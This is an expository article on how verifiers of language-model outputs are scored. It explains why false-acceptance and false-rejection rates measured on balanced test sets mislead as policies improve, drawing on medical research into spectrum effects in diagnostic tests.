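# Why verifier accuracy measured on balanced sets misleads as policies improve

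## Verifiers, and how their accuracy is measured

A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects another model's outputs. The model being checked is usually a large language model, and its output may be the answer to a mathematics problem, a computer program, a list of citations or one side of a conversation with a customer. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs, researchers call that model the policy. Other papers call it the "generator" or "solver".

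*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by how they check responses. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and tests whether it matches an answer key, by comparing strings, numbers or algebraic expressions. An execution-based checker runs a program against a suite of tests, or passes a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the response and judges it, with or without a reference answer. If a verifier produces a score, a threshold turns it into a verdict.

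All of these verifiers make mistakes. The answers "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a checker that compares strings will reject one if the answer key has the other. A test suite will pass a faulty program if no test triggers the fault.

### What people do with a verdict

The simplest use of a verifier is filtering. The policy produces several candidate answers, and the user keeps only those the verifier accepts. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied a version called rejection sampling, in which the policy keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. They reason that with unlimited tries, the chance that the final answer is correct equals the share of accepted answers that are correct. They subtract the policy's own accuracy from that share and call the difference the verifier gain. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*,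 drew 64 responses to each problem, discarded those the verifier rejected, and measured how many of the rest were correct. Academic conferences now also use filters to screen submissions for fabricated citations, and Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a benchmark for this task.

A verdict can also serve as a reward in training. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, and the verifier scores each 1 or 0. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Gupta and Joshi point out that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong outputs.

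Finally, people use verdicts to estimate how often a policy is right. They have a language model judge a few thousand responses and report the share it accepts as the policy's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this share generally differs from the true accuracy, because the judge accepts some wrong responses and rejects some correct ones, and these errors cancel out only by chance.

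### The two-by-two table

Scoring a verifier requires a reference standard, which is a procedure for determining which outputs are correct. It may be an answer key, a panel of experts or a human reader. In *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), at least two people labeled every response, and another annotator settled disagreements. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined the automated judge of a deployed food-ordering agent, using what human reviewers found in the full transcripts as the reference standard.

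The reference standard also determines what counts as wrong. A response that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is correct under an answer key but wrong under a strict grader. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a strict standard in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics. Their graders marked a step as incorrect even if its only flaw was that it followed from an earlier mistake.

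Suppose a verifier has judged 200 outputs, of which 100 are correct and 100 are wrong according to a reference standard.

| | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Rejected | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The false-acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, here 20 out of 100. The false-rejection rate (FRR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 10 out of 100. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so it doesn't depend on how many outputs the other column holds.

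Reading along the rows gives different quantities. Of the 110 accepted outputs, 20 are wrong, so the wrong share among accepted is about 18%. Of the 90 rejected outputs, 80 are wrong, or about 89%. The FAR is easy to confuse with the wrong share among accepted, and the two figures happen to be close on this set. The FAR is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, while the wrong share among accepted is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The latter is the error rate for a user who sees only accepted outputs.

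Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − FRR) + (1 − FAR)) / 2

In the example, balanced accuracy is (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 170 out of 200, which is also 85%. The two measures are always equal when a set has equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs.

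Verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can have very different error rates. A balanced accuracy of 85% could mean a FAR of 20% and an FRR of 10%, a FAR of 30% and an FRR of zero, or a FAR of zero and an FRR of 30%. Pandit and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the share of correct outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected, which is low if either share is low. A verifier that accepts every correct output but rejects only a tenth of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 55% but a harmonic mean of about 18%.

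Some papers rescale the score. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models write executable verifiers, uses a scale where a constant verdict scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100. As a fraction, this score equals 1 − FAR − FRR, which is 0.7 in the example, and statisticians call it Youden's index. It also appears in two of the uses above. In training, according to Gupta and Joshi, an imperfect verifier shrinks the learning signal to this fraction of its full size, provided that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the output is correct (dividing by the standard deviation brings in a further factor).

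It also appears in the repair that Lee and colleagues recommend for estimates of a policy's accuracy, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical surveys:

estimated accuracy = (share accepted − FAR) / (1 − FAR − FRR)

The verifier in the table accepts 110 of 200 outputs, or 55%, although only 50% are correct. The formula gives (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.50, which is the true share of correct outputs. Applying the formula requires the FAR and the FRR separately, so a published balanced accuracy is not enough.

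### Why researchers balance their test sets

A balanced set is a test set with about as many wrong outputs as correct ones. Models seldom produce outputs in that proportion, so researchers have to select for it. Yan and colleagues collected 176,000 responses to 8,000 questions from 22 models and had a language model provisionally sort them into correct and incorrect. They gave human annotators two responses of each sort per question, then kept 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response. Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers on eight of their 64 responses per problem, four correct and four wrong where the 64 included enough of each.

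Other researchers create the errors themselves. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) changes one figure at a time, by 0.5% to 20%, in the accounts of 43 large American companies. Kim and colleagues made many of their false citations by changing the title, authors or venue of real ones.

The practical reason for this is that labels take a lot of human work and a good policy produces few wrong outputs. The 200 responses in Hard2Verify, which contain 1,860 steps, took more than 500 hours of human work. If a policy errs once in twenty outputs, experts who grade 200 unselected outputs will find about ten errors, so a single verdict will change the measured FAR by about ten percentage points. To collect 100 errors, they would have to grade about 2,000 outputs. Experts can label more errors in the same time if they use errors from weaker models, errors planted on purpose, and candidates already sorted by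 a model that costs little to run.

A verifier can score well on accuracy without checking anything. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right on 90% of questions, where a rater who accepts every answer without reading it is also right 90% of the time. On a balanced set, that rater scores 50%, no better than chance. Rejecting every answer also scores well if most answers are wrong. The harder companion to VerifyBench has 291 correct responses and 709 wrong ones, and its headline figure is plain accuracy, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%.

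Instead of balancing the test set, a study can give valid and invalid cases equal weight in the score. Yin and colleagues have 1,566 valid test cases and 3,427 invalid ones, but they take the simple average of the acceptance rate on valid cases and the rejection rate on invalid ones, so the surplus of invalid cases doesn't favor a verifier that mostly rejects. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that check their own answers about medical images, uses the same weighting because plain accuracy depends on the proportion of correct and incorrect candidates. This weighting doesn't make the FAR estimate more precise, because that precision depends on how many wrong outputs the set contains.

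Comparability is perhaps the best argument for reporting separate rates for false and valid citations. Kim and colleagues have two public sets, one with 54.2% false citations and the other with 62.5%. A verifier that is better at catching false citations than at passing valid ones would have higher plain accuracy on the second set without having improved. Kim and colleagues therefore concentrate on the share of false citations caught and the share of valid ones wrongly flagged, which don't change merely because the proportions do. Readers can use these rates to compare verifiers across sets that different people assembled in different proportions, as long as the errors in those sets are similar in kind and difficulty.

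These are good reasons to balance the set or the score when comparing how well two verifiers separate the same correct outputs from the same wrong ones. But neither method measures the policy error rate, the share of a policy's outputs that are wrong. In the example, that share is 50% because the person who built the set chose it. The 18% of accepted outputs that are wrong therefore depends on that choice as much as on the verifier.

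### Translating between papers

"Positive" has no settled meaning in the literature. In most work on verifiers, a positive verdict means that the verifier accepts the output. Jin and colleagues note that they use the term this way too, although readers of a medical study might expect it to mean the presence of a disease. In work on error detection, a positive verdict means that the verifier reports an error. Panda counts a false positive when a verifier reports an error in clean accounts, and Kim and colleagues count one when it flags a valid citation. A false-positive rate of 5% therefore means that one in twenty wrong outputs is accepted under the first usage, and that one in twenty correct outputs is rejected under the second.

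A medical test, like an alarm, is positive when it detects a problem, so disease corresponds to a wrong output. Sensitivity, the share of sick people whom the test detects, corresponds to the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects, which is 1 − FAR. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears, corresponds to the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, which is 1 − FRR. Prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, corresponds to the policy error rate.

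| Quantity | Name if "positive" means accepted | Name if "positive" means flagged as wrong, as in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| FAR | False-positive rate; 1 − specificity | False-negative rate; 1 − sensitivity |
| FRR | False-negative rate; 1 − sensitivity | False-positive rate; 1 − specificity |
| Wrong share among accepted | 1 − precision | 1 − negative predictive value |
| Wrong share among rejected | Negative predictive value | Precision, or positive predictive value |
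| Policy error rate | 1 − the policy's accuracy | Prevalence |

Like "positive", the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" can change meaning between papers about language models. Lee and colleagues use sensitivity for the share of correct responses that a judge accepts, which medicine would call specificity. Zhang and colleagues use it as medicine does, for the share of real defects that a judge catches. The surest way to translate a paper's terms is to check what it counts as a false positive. If a false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, the false-positive rate is the FAR. If it is a correct output that the verifier rejects, the false-positive rate is the FRR.

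### What has to hold when the policy improves

Different uses of a verifier's verdicts require different figures. Filtering outputs requires the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Estimating a policy's accuracy requires the FAR and FRR on that policy's outputs, because the correction formula uses both. Training on verdicts requires the same two rates, and they must stay accurate as training changes the policy. A balanced set gives the FAR and FRR for the outputs it contained when it was collected. As a policy improves, its errors become rarer and may become harder to detect, so the question is which of these figures remain accurate, and for which uses.

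## What changes when errors become rare, and when they become subtler

As a policy improves, its errors usually become both rarer and subtler, but these two changes affect different figures. A prevalence shift is a change in how often errors occur while the kinds of error stay the same. A spectrum effect, a term from medicine, is a change in the FAR or FRR caused by a change in the mix of cases, such as their kind and difficulty.

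### What a verdict is worth

Let e be the policy error rate. A share e of all outputs is wrong, and the verifier accepts the fraction FAR of them. The remaining share, 1 − e, is correct, and the verifier accepts the fraction 1 − FRR of those. Accepted outputs therefore contain wrong and correct ones in the ratio e × FAR to (1 − e) × (1 − FRR). Written as odds, this is Bayes' rule:

odds that an accepted output is wrong = e / (1 − e) × FAR / (1 − FRR)

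The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so odds of 1/9 mean a 10% chance. The first factor depends only on how often the policy errs, and the second only on the verifier's two error rates. The same reasoning works for rejections:

odds that a rejected output is correct = (1 − e) / e × FRR / (1 − FAR)

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the first formula in inverted form. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by (1 − FRR) / FAR, and a single check can't improve them by more than that factor, however the policy produced the answer. The proof assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the policy's, given whether the output is correct. The arithmetic holds without this assumption if FAR and FRR are measured on the same outputs the formula is applied to. The assumption matters when people measure the two rates on one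 set of outputs and apply them to another, as they do with a balanced set.

### Rarer errors of the same kinds

Suppose a verifier has a FAR and an FRR of 10% each, and judges 10,000 outputs from policies of different quality.

| Policy error rate | Wrong outputs accepted | Wrong share among accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Correct share among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10% | 500 | 10% |
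| 20% | 200 | 2.7% | 800 | 31% |
| 10% | 100 | 1.2% | 900 | 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 0.6% | 950 | 68% |
| 2% | 20 | 0.2% | 980 | 84% |

The verifier's balanced accuracy is 90% in every row, so the rarity of errors alone makes its acceptances more reliable and its rejections less reliable. At a 50% policy error rate, one acceptance in ten and one rejection in ten are wrong. At 2%, only about one acceptance in 440 is wrong, but five rejections in six are.

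Those acceptances are safe mostly because 98% of the policy's outputs are correct before anyone checks them. Lu and colleagues' verifier gain subtracts the policy's own accuracy, so it can't exceed the policy's error rate. It falls from 40 percentage points in the top row to 1.8 in the bottom row.

Medical tests behave the same way, with a positive result corresponding to a verifier's rejection. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test that detects 90% of sick people and clears 80% of healthy ones. A positive result is right 82% of the time when half the people tested have the disease, but only 19% of the time when 5% have it. At 5%, a negative result is right 99% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from industry in which 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule. Only 32% of the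 responses flagged by the judge with the better balanced accuracy, 81%, had broken the rule.

Whether mistaken rejections matter depends on what happens after a rejection. If the policy tries again, they do little harm, because at a 2% error rate the verifier in the table accepts 88% of outputs and the policy needs 1.13 tries on average. If a conference used the verifier to look for fabricated citations, with the same error rate, five in six of the citations it flagged would be genuine.

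The table pools outputs from all problems, but a policy retries one problem at a time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore calculates success separately for each task, multiplying the chance that the verifier accepts something by the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose that a policy's 2% error rate comes entirely from problems it never solves. If a user discards rejected answers, 0.2% of the remaining answers are wrong. If the user instead makes the policy retry until the verifier accepts something, every one of those problems ends with a wrong answer, and the error rate is still 2%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a related pattern in mathematical reasoning, where an accepted answer was more likely to be wrong the more attempts the model had needed.

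### Does rarity raise the FAR?

Rarity alone does not change the share of errors that a verifier misses, because a verifier that sees one output at a time has no information about how many of the others are wrong. If wrong outputs are removed at random, the number of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts falls in proportion, and the share stays the same. The FAR is 10% in every row of the table.

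*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines a precise version of this condition, "prior probability shift", as a change in the proportions of two classes while the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. Here the classes are correct and wrong outputs. If only their proportions change, a FAR and an FRR measured before the shift are still good estimates after it.

Rarity can raise the FAR indirectly if it shifts the verifier's threshold. An engineer who finds that 84% of rejections are mistaken may loosen the threshold to reject fewer correct outputs, and the verifier will then accept more wrong ones too. A language model's threshold may also shift with its context. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that models became more lenient when their context contained an earlier round of auditing and repair. The share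 of errors they detected fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points on 929 incorrect solutions, while false alarms fell several times further. The earlier round triggered this shift, not the rarity of errors, but a model that judges a long run of correct outputs in one context could plausibly become more lenient too.

The opposite mistake is to treat the FAR as a fixed property of the verifier. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a primer for doctors, advises readers to consider sensitivity and specificity stable "for all intents and purposes", and mentions only in passing that they can vary with the people tested. They are stable when only prevalence changes. But an improving policy seldom changes only the prevalence of errors, because it doesn't eliminate them at random.

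### The FAR as an average over kinds of error

A verifier catches some kinds of error more easily than others. Its overall FAR is an average over those kinds, in which each kind counts in proportion to its share of the wrong outputs:

FAR = w₁ × FAR₁ + w₂ × FAR₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of wrong outputs that are of the first kind, FAR₁ is the share of those that the verifier accepts, and the w's add up to 1. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones. If 80% of the errors are obvious, the FAR is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18%. If 20% are obvious, it is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 70% = 57%. The FAR more than triples even though the verifier's acceptance rate for each kind of error stays the same.

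*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (Barton, Ethier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same point with rheumatoid arthritis. About 80% of patients have an antibody called rheumatoid factor in their blood. A perfect test for the antibody therefore detects about 80% of cases, but this figure averages over patients it always detects and patients it never detects. In juvenile arthritis, the antibody is more common when the disease starts later, so the test detects a larger share of older patients than of younger ones.

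The FAR can rise even if the policy makes no new subtle errors. Suppose 1,000 outputs include 400 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and the verifier accepts 90 of them, 20 obvious and 70 subtle. After further training, the policy makes only 25 obvious errors but the same 100 subtle ones. Its error rate has dropped from 50% to 12.5%, and the verifier now accepts about 71 wrong outputs. Errors have fallen by three quarters but accepted errors by only a fifth, because training removed mainly errors that the verifier would have caught. Zhou and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern: weak models contradict themselves, which verifiers detect, while strong models reason consistently from an early mistake to a coherent wrong answer.

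The mix of easy and hard cases can also change while the error rate stays the same. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* compares two hypothetical samples in which about half the people are ill. A test is almost always right if the sample consists of very sick and very healthy people, and does worse if most people are near the borderline. Something similar happens with language models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on two models whose accuracy on engineering questions differed by about one percentage point. One judge accepted 36% of the first model's wrong responses but 20% of the second's, a gap that the difference in error rates can't explain.

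Dividing errors into two kinds is a simplification. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives every wrong output its own chance of acceptance, so the FAR is the mean of these chances over the policy's errors. There is evidence that the chances vary a great deal between items. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item from each of seven language models on 150 items from VerifyBench. Verdicts on the same item were so strongly correlated (0.50 to 0.93) that ten of them carried no more information than one or two independent ones. A verifier that accepts a wrong output once will therefore probably accept it again.

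Filtering itself therefore changes the mix of errors. Of 80 obvious and 20 subtle errors, the verifier in the example accepts 4 obvious and 14 subtle ones. If it judges those 18 afresh, it will accept about 10 of them, or 56%, although its FAR on the original errors was 18%. Han gives a case where half the answers are wrong at the start and the average FAR is 30%. Among answers that pass five checks, 4.7% are wrong when the chance of acceptance varies from error to error, compared with only 0.24% if every error had the same chance.

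### Both changes together

Now let the policy error rate fall from 50% to 2% while the FAR rises from 10% to 60%. The FRR stays at 10%.

| Policy error rate | FAR | Balanced accuracy | Wrong share among accepted | Correct share among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 10% | 90% | 0.2% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% | 40% | 20% |
| 2% | 60% | 65% | 1.3% | 92% |

In the last row, the filter reduces the error rate only from 2% to about 1.3%. Someone who relied on the balanced-set results and adjusted for the lower error rate would expect 0.2%. Out of 10,000 outputs, the verifier catches 80 of the 200 errors and discards 980 correct outputs, about twelve for each error caught.

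The wrong share among accepted outputs can also hide the decline. It falls from 10% in the first row to 1.3% in the last entirely because the policy improved, even though the verifier became much worse at catching errors. Differences between policies can also distort comparisons between verifiers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a 2026 study of training with noisy rewards, a smaller verifier had a higher wrong share among accepted outputs than a larger one. But each had judged the outputs of a different policy, so the difference may partly reflect the policies.

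### If fewer errors get through, does the FAR matter?

One might object that users care about the errors they receive, not about rates. In the example, the number of accepted errors per 10,000 outputs falls from 500 to 120, even though the FAR rises sixfold. In general, the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted is e × FAR, which rises only if the FAR grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If no kind of error becomes more common among all outputs, and the verifier accepts each kind at the same rate as before, this share can't rise.

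A user who receives a fixed number of outputs and is harmed equally by every error is therefore better off with the improved policy. But if people respond to a better policy by asking it for ten times as many outputs, they will receive 1,200 accepted errors instead of 500. Subtle errors will also probably do more harm than obvious ones if the people who read the output are as likely to miss them as the verifier was.

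A falling number of accepted errors also doesn't show that the verifier is worth keeping. That depends on how many errors it removes, which the FAR affects, and how many correct outputs it rejects, which the FRR affects. Both rates also matter directly in training, because an imperfect verifier shrinks the learning signal to a fraction 1 − FAR − FRR of its full size. In the example, this fraction drops from 0.8 to 0.3.

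Estimates of a policy's accuracy also become less reliable. With a 2% error rate and a FAR of 60%, the verifier accepts 89.4% of outputs. If an evaluator applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old FAR of 10%, the estimated accuracy is (0.894 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 99.25%. The estimated error rate is then 0.75% instead of the true 2%, so the evaluator overstates how much the policy has improved.

A comparison between two policies can rank the worse one higher. In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, one model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. Estimates corrected with error rates from the weaker model's responses put the better model 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another. Much of this error came from the difference in FRR between the models, since one judge rejected 25% of the better model's correct responses and 1% of the weaker model's.

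### What reweighting can repair

A balanced set contains far too many errors to represent a good policy, but this is easily corrected by reweighting the outputs, which is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule. If the set has 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs and the policy errs 2% of the time, each correct output counts 1.96 times and each wrong one 0.04 times. A verifier with a FAR and an FRR of 10% accepts 90 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, which count as 176.4 and 0.4 after reweighting. The wrong share among accepted outputs is 0.4 / 176.8, or 0.2%, as in the first table.

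This correction works for any prevalence shift, including the shift researchers create by balancing a set. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes such balancing as a frequent cause of prevalence shift and Bayes' rule as the way to correct for it. Lee and colleagues tested the equivalent for accuracy estimates, the Rogan–Gladen correction, in a simulation where half of the responses under evaluation were correct. The correction stayed unbiased as they varied the share of correct responses in the labeled set from 25% to 75%. But they assumed that the judge's error rate on correct responses was the same in both sets, and likewise its error rate on wrong responses. Collot and colleagues make the same assumption when they recommend balanced accuracy because it doesn't depend on prevalence. They acknowledge that a judge that favors certain models would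 violate this assumption.

Reweighting can't correct a spectrum effect, because it gives every wrong output the same weight. If 80% of the errors in the set are obvious, 80% are still obvious after reweighting, and the FAR is still 18%. For a policy that errs 2% of the time, the reweighted estimate is that 0.4% of accepted outputs are wrong. If 80% of the policy's actual errors are subtle, the true figure is 1.3%.

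Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe a hypothetical doctor interpreting a test for bacterial infection. One report compares hospital patients who have an infection with orthopedic patients who don't, and puts both sensitivity and specificity at 97%. The doctor adjusts for the 10% prevalence among the practice's own patients and concludes that a positive result is right 78% of the time. Another report, from the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so at the same prevalence a positive result is right only half the time. The doctor adjusted correctly for prevalence in both cases, but that couldn't correct sensitivity and specificity figures measured on the wrong patients.

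An evaluator could in principle weight each kind of error differently. In the example, counting each obvious error a quarter as much and each subtle error four times as much would bring the FAR to the correct 57%. But to choose these weights, the evaluator must know how common each kind is among the current policy's errors, including those the verifier accepts. The estimate would also depend mostly on the 20 subtle errors in the set, giving it a standard error of about eight percentage points. And weighting can't account for kinds of error missing from the set. For example, a set of accounts with single altered figures can't show how often a verifier misses a misapplied accounting rule. Han therefore insists on measuring false acceptance on the policy's own errors, not on synthetic errors or those of other models.

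## How the accuracy of medical tests varies with the patients tested

Medical researchers began documenting spectrum effects in the 1970s and have since compared thousands of studies of test accuracy. In their terms, a higher FAR means lower sensitivity, and a higher FRR means lower specificity.

### A cancer test that disappointed

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) argued in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* that a study of a diagnostic test needs a broad range of both sick and healthy people. Without it, a test may look better than it is, both at confirming a disease and at ruling it out. One of their two examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that some tumors release.

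*Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, by Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, recounts the history of that test. An early study measured CEA in 36 people with advanced colorectal cancer and found raised levels in 35 of them, a sensitivity of 97%. Levels were much lower in healthy people and in people with various other conditions. The test looked promising for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. Later studies tried it on people with less advanced colorectal cancer, and on people with other cancers or digestive disorders that a doctor might mistake for it. Accuracy fell so far that doctors stopped using CEA for diagnosis or screening, and kept it only for monitoring patients already known to have the disease.

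The early and late CEA studies may have differed in more than their patients. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues, 1992) held almost everything else constant. The study included 366 consecutive adults whom doctors at one emergency department and walk-in clinic were checking for a urinary tract infection. Before any test, the doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff who didn't know that estimate then ran a dipstick test, which detects nitrite and an enzyme from white blood cells, and grew a culture as the reference standard.

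The dipstick detected 92% of infections in the 107 patients with many typical symptoms, whose estimated probability of infection was above 50%, and 56% in the other 259. Both groups were tested with the same strips in the same laboratory. The second figure is imprecise, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, 79%, is below the lower end for the first group, 82%.

### Known cases and known controls

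The early CEA study compared people already known to have cancer with people known not to have it. Medical researchers call this a two-group or case–control design. The alternative is to enroll everyone who arrives with a certain complaint, as Lachs and colleagues did, and find out afterwards who is ill. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, advise doctors that equal numbers of sick and healthy patients suggest a two-group design. A balanced set for testing verifiers has a similar design, because its makers collect wrong and correct outputs separately and decide how many of each to include.

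One of the design's two weaknesses is that the researchers set the prevalence. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of spinal epidural abscess, an infection near the spinal cord, which matched 63 patients who had an abscess with 126 who had spine pain but no abscess. Five patients with an abscess and one without had all three classic symptoms, so the study put the chance of an abscess in a patient with all three at five in six, or 83%. That figure holds only if a third of all patients with spine pain have an abscess. If one in a hundred does, the same data give a chance of 9%.

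Bayes' rule corrects that mistake, but not the other weakness of separate sampling, its tendency to pick extreme patients. Kohn and colleagues call them the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a pregnancy test tried at an antenatal clinic, where the women are either plainly pregnant or friends and relatives who almost certainly aren't. The test would do worse in the wider community, where some women are only a few days or weeks pregnant. Researchers can also make a study too easy by dropping patients with ambiguous test results, which according to Kohn and colleagues tends to raise both sensitivity and specificity.

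Two large comparisons estimate how much the design inflates accuracy. Both use the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 4 / 0.25 = 16. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Studies with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios three times as high as those in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling the ratio would make the 80% test appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of about 87%.

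Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used. They separated out the extreme version of the design, which compares severe cases with healthy controls. Studies with this design had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary patients, enough to make the 80% test look like a 90% one. But there were only five such studies, and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are also compatible with no inflation. The five studies came from two meta-analyses. One, on a laboratory test for certain bacterial infections, showed severe inflation, while the other, on a questionnaire about alcohol abuse, showed much less.

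The other 37 two-group studies had ratios only 1.1 times as high as those in studies of ordinary patients (0.4 to 3.4). That estimate is imprecise too, but it fits the view that the harm comes from choosing extreme cases and controls rather than from sampling the two groups separately. By the same reasoning, a balanced set does little harm if it fairly samples both the current policy's errors and its correct outputs. A set of planted errors, or of errors from much weaker models, is more like a study that compares severe cases with healthy controls.

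Rutjes and colleagues warn that the diagnostic odds ratio can miss faults that push sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. Balanced accuracy has the same weakness. Sensitivity and specificity often move in opposite directions when a disease goes from common to rare among the patients tested.

### From common disease to rare disease

Usher-Smith and colleagues write that a test developed where a disease is common tends to have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. For a verifier, this corresponds to a higher FAR and a lower FRR.

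A French study of the cervical smear shows both changes. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reanalyzed data on 1,781 women. Some were attending routine screening, and doctors had referred the others to a clinic after an abnormal smear. Every woman had a new smear and then the reference standard, an examination of the cervix with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal.

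| Setting | Women | Share with disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | 76.5% |
| Screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | 82% |

The smear missed 7% of the women with disease in the clinic and 30% in screening, a more than fourfold increase. Yet its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is higher in screening, so someone who looked only at that average would conclude that the test worked better there.

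Even after adjusting for prevalence, a screening doctor who relied on the clinic's figures would have underestimated how many women with a clear smear have the disease. With the clinic's sensitivity and specificity and a prevalence of 5.3%, Bayes' rule predicts that 0.65% of these women have it. The rates from the screening group give about 1.8%, nearly three times as many.

*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest body of evidence. It covers 6,909 accuracy studies from 552 meta-analyses and leaves out two-group studies, whose prevalence is artificial. Within each meta-analysis, it compares the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. The odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times as high in the high-prevalence studies, and the odds of clearing a healthy person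 were 0.47 times as high. With these odds ratios, a test with 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity where the disease is common would have about 80% sensitivity and about 90% specificity where it is rare.

These are averages over many tests, and the shift in sensitivity is modest compared with those for the dipstick and the smear. An earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses, which Murad and colleagues also discuss, found changes of up to 40 percentage points in individual cases. Specificity tended to fall there as prevalence rose, but sensitivity followed no consistent pattern. Reviewers seldom look for either change, and of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied Murad and colleagues' data, only 14 discussed spectrum effects and seven compared results by prevalence.

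Sometimes the share of positive results alone shows that a test's published sensitivity and specificity don't transfer to other patients. Von Schrottenberg, Toussaint and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires*, studied a pair of questionnaires for somatic symptom disorder, in which physical symptoms cause excessive distress. In a specialist clinic where 56% of patients had the disorder, the questionnaires had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 70%. At that specificity, about 30% of people should test positive even if nobody is ill, but only 9% of 420 patients at general practices in Bavaria did.

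Specificity must therefore have been much higher in general practice. Von Schrottenberg and colleagues conclude that sensitivity must also have been lower, but that depends on how common the disorder was, which they couldn't measure. If 8% of the patients had it, an unchanged sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96% would explain the result. If more than about 13% had it, sensitivity must have fallen. The same check works for a verifier. If it rejects 5% of a policy's outputs, a published FRR of 10% can't be right for that policy unless the verifier rejects wrong outputs less often than correct ones.

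### Why the rates change

A disease's prevalence does not by itself change a test's sensitivity or specificity, so their association with prevalence must come from something that varies with it. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is a proxy for the mix of patients tested.

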